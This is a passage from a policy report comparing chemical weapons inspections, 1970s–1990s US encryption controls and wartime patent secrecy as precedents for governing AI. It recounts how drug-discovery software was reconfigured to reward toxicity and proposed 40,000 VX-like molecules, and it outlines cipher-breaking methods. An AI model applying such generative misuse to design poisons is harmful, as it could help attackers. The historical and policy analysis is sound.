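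### What inspectors count

The treaty uses three public lists, called schedules, to guide inspections. They group known chemicals by the danger they pose and how much industry uses them. Governments collect figures on these chemicals from companies and declare them to the OPCW every year. The thresholds for declaration are higher for chemicals with more peaceful uses.

| Group | What it contains | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that opens a plant to routine inspection |
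|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and close precursors with almost no civilian use | 100 grams for most research; any amount for work on protection | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration amount |
| Schedule 3 | Toxic chemicals and precursors that industry makes in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
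| Unlisted organic chemicals | Products of plants that might be able to switch to weapons work | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Most university chemists never reach any of these amounts, so the rules place few requirements on research.

In a routine inspection, a team compares a plant's records and equipment with its declaration and checks that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025, 210 for 2026 and 241, its full annual target, for 2027. Only six missions in 2025 involved taking and analyzing samples. Thousands of plants are open to inspection, so many go years between visits.

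A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The accused country can't refuse, although it may cover up secrets unrelated to the suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so might expose its intelligence sources or provoke a demand in return, and if the inspectors found nothing, a country that had cheated would look innocent.

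The treaty has done best at destroying weapons that countries admitted to having. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Inspectors made 2,053 visits to destruction sites, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Fourteen countries declared 97 production facilities, then destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. Armies probably gave up chemical weapons more easily because masks and protective suits had made the weapons less useful against other armies. Governments may be less willing to give up AI that finds flaws in an enemy's computers.

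### Export licenses without a treaty

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and it had bought much of what it needed from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to close the gaps between their rules. The Australia Group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Its members agree on common lists of precursors, equipment and related know-how and software, and each requires its companies to get a license before exporting them. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, and they consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

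The group has no treaty or inspectors. Its members have no legal duty to follow its lists, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. The lists are therefore easier to update than a treaty, but countries outside the group have no say in them. Some developing countries have long complained that the suppliers' rules conflict with the Convention's promise of free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes.

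The group's controls on know-how exempt basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain, which protects open chemistry. If governments copied that exemption for AI, an open-weight model might be exempt from export controls as soon as its developer published it.

### Use after the ban

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The OPCW verified the destruction of the weapons Syria declared, but repeatedly reported that the declaration was incomplete. It also documented many later chemical attacks and found the Syrian armed forces responsible for several of them. Its members did not give it the power to assign blame until June 2018, according to the encyclopedia entry *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. They suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

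Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. By November 2025 the inspectors had visited 19 sites, including 15 suspected ones, and concluded that Syria should have declared at least two more locations. Inspectors got wide access only after the government that had hidden the program fell, as in Syria, or lost a war, as in Iraq in 1991. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that members restored those rights in July 2026.

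Several of the attacks in Syria used chlorine, which isn't on any schedule. Dropping it on a town was plainly illegal under the general purpose criterion, but routine counts of chlorine could not have given a warning. Tear gas poses a similar problem in Ukraine, because police may use it but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories confirmed that grenade and soil samples Ukraine had collected along the front line contained CS, a tear gas. But members don't have to accept regular inspections of their tear gas, so the OPCW can't verify that they keep it only for policing.

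The Novichok poisonings exposed a weakness in the lists. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile.

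The general purpose criterion already banned Novichoks as weapons, but no schedule included them, so nobody had to declare them. Members agreed unanimously to add them in November 2019, about 20 months after the attack. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list.

The treaty also depends on its members paying for it. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on November 23 that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues. The OPCW's new head told staff that it would pause operational activities in December. An international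 inspectorate for AI could face the same problem, especially if its largest funder also had the most to hide.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that designs medicines. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to speak at a conference about how its technology could be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us," the company's researchers wrote with two security experts in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), which describes how they responded to the invitation.

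The company's software, MegaSyn, invents molecules and scores them with models that predict their effects on the body. It normally rewards molecules for acting on a disease and penalizes them for being toxic. The researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity and steered the search toward compounds like VX, a nerve agent. In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included VX and other known warfare agents, even though the training data had not contained these nerve agents. The models predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The work needed only some programming, open data and a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

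The researchers left details of their method out of the paper but let its reviewers see them. Ekins, one of the researchers, recalls in slides for a later talk that Spiez approved the text before they submitted it, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more (*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*). These cuts probably hindered amateurs more than specialists, because the paper still revealed the main idea and mentioned that similar open-source software was readily available. In the slides, Ekins credits the paper with getting more people to engage with the danger, but also asks whether the work should have been done at all.

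The obvious objection is that a proposed molecule still has to be made. Nobody made any of the 40,000, and their toxicity was a computer's prediction. Some might be unstable or impossible to produce. Making one would also take ingredients, equipment, a workable recipe and the practical skill to fix what goes wrong. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by 15 experts, lists much the same barriers. Anyone who could overcome them could also make a known agent, and would have little need for a new one.

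This objection seems right about most terrorists, but it applies less to a government or a well-equipped group that wants an unlisted poison. The experts write that thousands of chemical relatives of known agents may be about as lethal and still fall outside current controls. The general purpose criterion bans all of them as weapons. But the Urbina study threatens the schedules, because members took 20 months to add the Novichoks and a computer can propose thousands of candidates in an afternoon.

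The practical barriers may also be falling. AI tools can now suggest how to make a molecule, and "cloud laboratories" let customers send instructions over the internet to robots that carry out experiments. A RAND study cited in the report identified 15 organizations offering such services. A customer who used both might never buy a suspicious ingredient, so the experts warn that monitoring purchases may give incomplete information. But the laboratory's owner can still check the customer's identity and refuse the work.

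### What the OPCW has done about AI

The expert group worked through 2025 and published its report in March 2026. The group wrote that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Many of its 16 recommendations are about how the OPCW could use AI itself, for example to process declarations or train inspectors. To counter misuse, the group recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs, such as unusual requests to chemistry software, and keep track of companies that offer such software without checking who their users are.

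The group also wants the OPCW to use AI to look for ways of making known agents from uncontrolled ingredients, so that it can find gaps in the schedules before anyone exploits them. That would be useful defensive work, but publishing the results would be dangerous, so an organization built on open chemistry would need to keep some of them secret.

Member states have not yet decided which of these ideas to adopt. In March 2026, the *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of India to the OPCW* called for consultations on the recommendations, including their cost, and for human oversight of any AI the organization uses. The OPCW's budget for 2026 and 2027 proposed one new post covering AI, data science and knowledge management.

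### Could a purpose rule work for AI code?

An AI rule based on the Convention might ban any model or program that could help someone carry out a serious attack, unless its holder had it for a permitted purpose and on a scale consistent with that purpose. Researchers could still publish most of their work. Defenders could keep dangerous tools under declared conditions, much as the Convention lets countries keep small amounts of nerve agent to test masks. Governments would need to agree on which abilities count as dangerous and pass laws that bind private developers. They would also need evidence of what people were using the software for.

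Evidence would be the hardest to get, because purpose under the Convention is inferred largely from quantity, which reveals little about the purpose of software. A security company and a criminal gang each need only one copy of a model's weights, and deleting one copy doesn't show that no others exist. Software also needs no special plant and leaves no chemical traces. An inspector who visited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals before and during the experiment would have seen the same program running on the same kind of computer. Fabio Urbina, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that the process "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

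If a model runs on its developer's servers, inspectors could partly rely on records of use instead of quantities. They could check whether a customer's logged requests fit the purpose the customer has declared. The OPCW report similarly suggests that identity checks and activity logs could supplement the monitoring of chemicals and equipment. But checking requests would mean reading people's conversations and companies' research plans, which is far more intrusive than weighing drums of chemicals. Measuring how much computing customers use is less intrusive, and it could reveal a large operation, such as thousands of copies of a model attacking networks at once. However, it would reveal little about their purpose, because a large legitimate business may use just as much computing.

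Neither measure helps much with an open-weight model on a private computer, or with a mathematical result that breaks a cipher. Someone who knows such a result may be planning to repair the cipher or to read other people's messages, and an inspector has nothing to count until they act. In these cases a purpose rule would work like ordinary criminal law, punishing people after an attack if investigators could find them.

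## Cryptography from the 1970s to 2000: the attempt to control research and code

The US government tried for about 25 years to control cryptography, the branch of mathematics used to design codes. Governments did almost all the work in this field until university researchers began publishing on it in the 1970s. The NSA tried to restrict their papers and, later, the software based on them. This is the closest precedent for AI, because officials were trying to control ideas and files, which anyone could copy and inspectors could not count.

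### A letter and a secrecy order

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to read it. Two people who wanted to write to each other in secret once had to agree on a key first, usually by meeting or sending a courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this step, known as public-key encryption. Each person has two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner's secret key can decrypt it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT turned the idea into a working system, RSA. They offered a report on it to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and got 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in *Stanford Magazine*.

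In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member, Joseph Meyer, warning that publishing work on encryption might break the arms export rules. These rules required a license to send cryptographic equipment or related technical data abroad. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

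Hellman was due to present new work at a Cornell University conference that October. Stanford's lawyer told him he could legally go ahead and the university would defend him, but added, as Hellman remembers it, "we can't go to jail for you". The lawyer also advised against letting students speak, since a long court case would be harder on them. Hellman gave the talk with two of his students on stage beside him. The government took no action.

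The NSA had a stronger legal position when researchers applied for patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee sought a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret under the Invention Secrecy Act, a 1951 law on inventions that might harm national security. Davida could face two years in prison for telling anyone but federal agents how the device worked. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, officials gave Davida no reason, end date or way to appeal.

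After protests, the Patent Office lifted the order in June 1978. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become NSA director the previous summer, called the order a "bureaucratic error" because the material was already in print. Middle managers had made the decision, and the agency had no procedure for challenging them. The NSA also missed the more important invention, RSA. It had reviewed and approved the grant application for the work that led to RSA, but according to the agency's internal history, the wording was too general for anyone to "spot the threat".

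### Inman's case for control

Inman was the first NSA director to argue in public for limits on outside research. He said that academics might rediscover the methods his agency used to read foreign messages, and that foreign governments would then see the papers and change their codes. He said academics might also work out principles on which American codes depended. Governments keep cipher machines for decades. Some still in service in the early 1980s dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

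He conceded that none of the academics' ideas so far was new to the government. His staff worried about what "some of these same bright minds" might achieve within ten years. He wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, but the NSA's history describes his bill as "dead on arrival" in a Congress that was trying to remove trade from Pentagon control.

Inman also proposed that any restriction cover only a small core of critical information. The government would have to prove its case to a judge, perhaps in a special court that could hear secrets, and compensate anyone who lost money. The arms export rules offered much less protection. In May 1978 the Justice Department had advised the president's science adviser that these rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on private scientists' cryptographic ideas. The department thought a review system with precise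 guidelines and proper safeguards might be lawful.

The government did not release this opinion. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations complained that academics negotiating with the NSA still had not received a copy more than two years later. The committee also found no basis for any claim that private cryptographic ideas were "born classified".

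Outsiders had to take much of Inman's argument on trust. He told Congress of documented cases in which publication had cost the country vital intelligence, but he could not describe them in an open hearing. He may well have been right, but outsiders could not compare that loss with the harm from weak civilian encryption. Hellman was already arguing that businesses were coming to depend on computers, and that poor commercial encryption was itself a threat to national security.

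### Reviewing papers by consent

Since Congress wouldn't pass a law, the NSA asked for cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Its members did not seek security clearances. They agreed to assume, without seeing the evidence, that some papers could endanger the country. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed, and in 1981 they recommended a trial of voluntary review.

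Under this scheme, an author sent a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency was to return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author and the journal were free to ignore the result. Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would be the first step toward a compulsory one. He also doubted that anyone could separate basic research from its applications.

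By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two and resolved both cases with their authors. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) nevertheless calls the scheme a failure and repeats a judgment that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The two accounts may be compatible, because a few cooperative institutions could have supplied many of the 46 papers while others did not take part. MIT, for example, already routinely sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA.

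The review lasted about a decade before, as Inman recalled, it "fell apart" as the uses of encryption multiplied. The NSA had never fully trusted it, because a "blockbuster" paper might get past it. Wallerstein thought the model suited cryptography because only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them colleagues, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA had the expertise to judge the papers, and few of them caused trouble. AI research as a whole has far too many authors for such a review, but the handful of companies that build the leading models are more like that small field.

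Officials also tried to control research through its funding. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman refused, fearing that the NSA would classify his results. The foundation gave him a grant that December, on condition that he report anything that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing it.

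### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The argument soon widened to Soviet use of American science in general. In August 1982 officials forced the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an engineering conference in San Diego by threatening export penalties. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it came from universities or open publication.

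Corson's panel recommended leaving university research open unless it met all four of these conditions:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and concerns methods of production.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or any other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

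Even then, the government might need only a contract that let an agency see a manuscript and request changes within 60 days, while the university kept the right to publish. Much of today's AI research would easily pass the first two tests but fail the fourth, because Chinese laboratories are also a source of such research.

President Reagan adopted a similar approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it, and agencies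 must consider whether classification is needed before they award the money. Officials therefore should not fund open research and later ask the researcher informally to keep the results secret.

The directive has an exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes", which leaves room for export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive also excludes proprietary research and industrial development. It therefore favors openness for a professor who studies AI on a federal grant, but does not cover a company that develops an unpublished training method with its own money.

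### Encryption software as a munition

The NSA had more success with products than with papers. The arms export rules covered encryption software as well as equipment. From 1992 officials gave quick approval to some software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker who tries every key faces at most:

- 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, for a 40-bit key
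- 2⁵⁶, or about 72,000 trillion, for a 56-bit key
- 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, for a 128-bit key

Netscape sold its web browser, the leading one of the mid-1990s, with 128-bit encryption in the United States and 40-bit encryption abroad. No computer could try every 128-bit key, but in August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

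The NSA had already weakened a cipher for domestic use. In the 1970s IBM designed what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and federal agencies used for decades. The NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made DES 256 times easier to break by trying every key. In 1979 Inman called the charge that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it "totally false", but Corrigan-Gibbs found an account of the bargaining over the key in the agency's own declassified history.

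Free software was much harder to control through export licenses. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave ordinary users strong public-key encryption. Others posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. US investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but the government couldn't have recovered the copies already abroad.

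The rules also did not restrict printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's human-readable source code as a book. Two years later Zimmermann's company published a new version in volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages, which volunteers in Europe legally scanned to rebuild the program. The State Department had already told the engineer Philip Karn that he could export a textbook containing encryption programs but not a disk with the same programs on it. This distinction did little for security, since a determined foreigner could scan or type in the printed code, but it spared the government from having to defend a ban on a book.

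### Bernstein and Junger

Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption system, Snuffle, as a paper and as source code, but officials told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995, and in 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, by two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other precisely. It also objected that officials could refuse a license without clear standards, a firm deadline or review by a judge. The panel expressed no view on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Later that year the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did.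 *Bernstein* is influential, but because it was withdrawn it does not bind any court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but not the electronic version. He sued and lost in 1998 because the district judge regarded the code mainly as a working device. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. It added that judges should also consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

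### The Clipper chip and the retreat

The Clinton administration tried to supply strong encryption that the police could open. On April 16, 1993, it announced "a voluntary program to improve security and privacy of telephone communications", as the computing society ACM (1994) records. The program centered on the Clipper chip, which used a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The maker gave each chip its own key and split that key between two government agencies. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Each encrypted call carried a short block of data that identified the chip and let investigators who had both halves recover the key for that call.

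In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the Clipper chip. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to verify the block of data that gave investigators access to the encryption key. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then communicate with strong encryption that investigators could not decrypt. Blaze's method was too slow for ordinary telephone calls, but it showed that outside testing could find flaws in a system built in secret. Few people outside government bought the devices. Foreign customers had little reason to choose a product whose keys the US government held, and criminals could use something else.

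The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended gradually relaxing export controls. Unlike the group that agreed to review papers in 1981, most of the committee's members had received secret briefings. They concluded that the public could debate the policy without classified information. That November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, but companies still needed export licenses.

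The US government made its main retreat in January 2000. It let companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a one-time review, and let programmers post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Several pressures had built up by then. American firms were losing sales, internet shopping needed strong encryption, many members of Congress backed a bill to loosen the rules, and the government risked losing *Bernstein*. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so when Washington refused an export, the buyer often went to a foreign supplier instead.

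### How long the secrets lasted

Two discoveries give a rough measure of how long secrecy can keep a mathematical idea from outsiders.

Researchers at the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's counterpart to the NSA, discovered public-key encryption before Diffie and Hellman. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible. Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found essentially Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on a key in 1974. The open discoveries followed in 1976 and 1977, so the general idea stayed secret for about six years, RSA for four and the key agreement method for two. Britain gained almost nothing from being first, because GCHQ made little use of the work and did not reveal it until 1997.

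Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. In this attack, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. In a weak cipher, some differences turn up too often, and the pattern reveals part of the key. IBM's designers knew of the method by 1974, and the NSA knew of it too. IBM strengthened DES against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. In the meantime, designers who did not know of it produced ciphers with no defense against it, including FEAL, which researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987.

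Demand probably explains some of the difference. Several outsiders in the mid-1970s were looking for a way to share keys, because computer networks would soon need one. Hardly anyone outside government was studying how to attack ciphers like DES, and the few who were had no training in the secret methods. Both figures also come from a time when a few dozen people worked openly in the field. A comparable discovery would probably stay secret for less time now, because far more cryptographers, as well as AI systems, are searching for the same results. Two cases are a small sample, and the sample is biased toward short-lived secrets because it cannot include methods that outsiders have never found.

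### When code counts as speech

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Lower courts have mostly followed *Junger* in protecting what code expresses while letting the government regulate what it does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these cases to possible rules that would classify AI research or require developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

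They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running models, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably does not protect weights. Engineers don't explain ideas to each other by listing trillions of numbers, and weights work more like instructions to a machine. This seems the more likely outcome, but a court could decide that weights are protected, since some developers release them so that other researchers can study them.

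A rule classifying private AI research would be a prior restraint of the kind courts distrust most. The leading test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In the *Progressive* case, one judge found that the government had met a similar test.

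Mark and Scher expect the government to need hard evidence, and in September 2025 they wrote that no one had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. Officials could offer more evidence now, since government institutes have watched models break into simulated company networks. But officials would have to show that the paper in question would cause the damage, which is much harder than showing that AI in general is dangerous.

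An approval rule would be easier to defend. Courts accept licensing of speech if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, lets applicants go to court and makes the government justify a refusal. If the rule restricted particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, it would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. If it regulated what a model can do, regardless of any message, it would only need to be substantially related to an important interest. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive a court challenge. Congress would have to pass a new law to create it, as with a classification rule.

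The government's best reply starts from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to give designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, because any help could free resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Officials could argue that a powerful model would similarly reduce the money and expertise attackers need, whatever its developer intended, and that a release is permanent, so a court that waits for proof of harm will act too late. Judges have also often upheld limits on software because of what it does. In 2008, for example, a federal court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor.

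This reply is fairly strong for model weights and finished hacking tools, but weaker for a scientific paper. *Holder* concerned people who worked directly with named groups, and the Court stressed that the law left everyone free to speak independently about those groups. A publication ban would cover mathematicians with no connection to any enemy. A paper showing how to break a cipher is also closer to ordinary speech than a program is, and the Justice Department's 1978 opinion addressed that kind of work.

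The government can avoid most of this difficulty by getting people to agree to secrecy. In 1980 the Supreme Court held Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to his promise to let the agency review his writing, although the government did not claim that his book revealed any secrets. The security clearances that the NSA was considering for AI cryptography as of December 7, 2026, would involve similar promises, which would bind a company's employees far more securely than an order would bind people who had never agreed to secrecy.

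### What the controls achieved

The export rules slowed the spread of strong encryption, mostly among people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Some American companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker one at home too. Others, such as Lotus, bargained with the government. In 1996 Lotus gave foreign users of its Notes email software 64-bit keys but let the NSA read 24 of those bits, so the agency had to search only the remaining 40. The Swedish press reported in 1997 that members of the country's parliament were using this version.

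Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners had adopted encryption much more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less than it had feared. The controls may partly explain the slow adoption, but Inman's simpler explanation was that almost nobody outside governments wanted encryption at first. If he was right, the danger from the academics' papers had been overstated.

The controls did not stop the research, the foreign products or PGP. They also did not stop capable governments and careful criminals, whose messages the NSA most wanted to read, from using strong encryption. They mainly burdened ordinary customers, who had no reason to study key lengths. Inman eventually changed his mind about where the danger lay. After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter, he said that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could get good encryption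 into use.

Some of the weakened encryption outlasted the rules that produced it, because many programmers never removed the export-grade options they had built into web software in the 1990s. In March 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers and websites, including an NSA website, into using those old keys. The attacker could then break a key within hours using about $100 of rented computing.

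## What restriction has cost science: wartime patents and the bird flu papers

Restriction produced export-grade encryption keys, a harm that researchers could still find and demonstrate years later. Most of the harm secrecy does to science is harder to see, because it consists of papers and inventions that never came to exist. Two episodes left enough of a record to examine. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office sealed about 11,000 inventions and then released nearly all of them at once, so an economist could later compare them with inventions that had stayed open. In 2011 and 2012, American and Dutch officials held up two papers on bird flu, and governments are still arguing over the rules for such research.

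### Eleven thousand sealed inventions

On July 1, 1940, Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep secret any invention whose disclosure might harm public safety or defense. Examiners passed sensitive applications to reviewers from four war agencies, and one reviewer's recommendation was enough for an order. The inventor got a standard letter that froze the patent, warned of punishment and offered no appeal. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. In the peak year for each field, secrecy orders covered 71 percent of the cryptography applications that later became patents and 61 percent of those on radar.

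Nearly all the remaining orders ended on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 were still in force at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

Gross started with nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He identified 8,475 sealed applications from wartime records, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the mass release did not apply to them. He measured follow-on invention by counting citations, the references in later patents to earlier related work.

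Reviewers picked out important inventions to seal, so a simple comparison of sealed and open patents would mislead. Sealed patents eventually drew more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore compared sealed patents with open ones from the same technical class and filing year, and asked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. The extra wait for a patent fell from about two and a half years for applications sealed in 1940 to almost nothing for those sealed in 1945.

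He also examined 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered sealing but left open. These patents did not show the same pattern, which suggests that the results don't merely reflect the kind of invention reviewers considered sealing.

Among inventors without a wartime research contract, later patents were nearly 15 percent more likely to cite a sealed invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The difference came mostly from inventions filed three or four years after the sealed one, and then it faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on work. Other inventors eventually built on the sealed ideas but started late. He found no such loss for the government's research contractors, who could ask permission to share sealed inventions with trusted firms. When contractors and all other inventors are combined, the effect disappears.

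Some firms also left the fields where officials had ordered their work kept secret. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all kept secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a firm with almost none kept secret, after allowing for their prewar records. For firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the gap was 67 points. The overall effect lasted until at least 1960, but Gross found no clear effect on large firms or contractors.

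To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched five catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. A typical edition contained about a tenth of the terms from patents not reviewed for secrecy. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from sealed patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The search covered only one company, and its customers may have found substitutes elsewhere.

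### What the orders protected

Gross also tested whether the secrecy worked. He tracked 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents in the full text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, stems from patents under secrecy orders did not become more common relative to the others. Their use then jumped as the orders ended.

That is good evidence that the orders, together with the military's other secrecy rules, kept sealed technology out of American publications. It is much weaker evidence that the enemy lacked the technology, since German engineers had their own radar throughout the war.

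The study has other limits. The Patent Office printed citations only from February 1947, so Gross could not count follow-on work that reached the public before then. Firms that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets. Gross doubts this, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones. He also can't say whether secrecy slowed American invention as a whole. The most heavily sealed fields grew quickly both before and after the war.

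De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) fill some of these gaps in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, a study of peacetime secrecy orders. They examined patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that officials sealed and later released. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they counted citations to the older patents on which each sealed invention had built, and compared these with similar older patents whose successors had stayed open. Where an order lasted more than three years, the older patents received 41 percent fewer citations during the secrecy. The loss was 45 percent when they also counted the five years after publication. A statistical method better suited to counts gave estimates of 29 and 33 percent.

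The most convincing check by de Rassenfosse and colleagues used secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. Patents then took about two years to be published, so these orders didn't delay publication, and the researchers found no loss of citations. They did find a loss among companies without defense contracts, which had less reason to hide their own work. Still, they could not observe inventions that nobody tried to patent.

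A 1999 law, by contrast, increased disclosure by making most American patent applications public 18 months after filing. An analysis published by CEPR, a network of economists, found more patenting and more research spending after the change, although 26 Nobel laureates had warned that early disclosure would discourage inventors.

### The Invention Secrecy Act today

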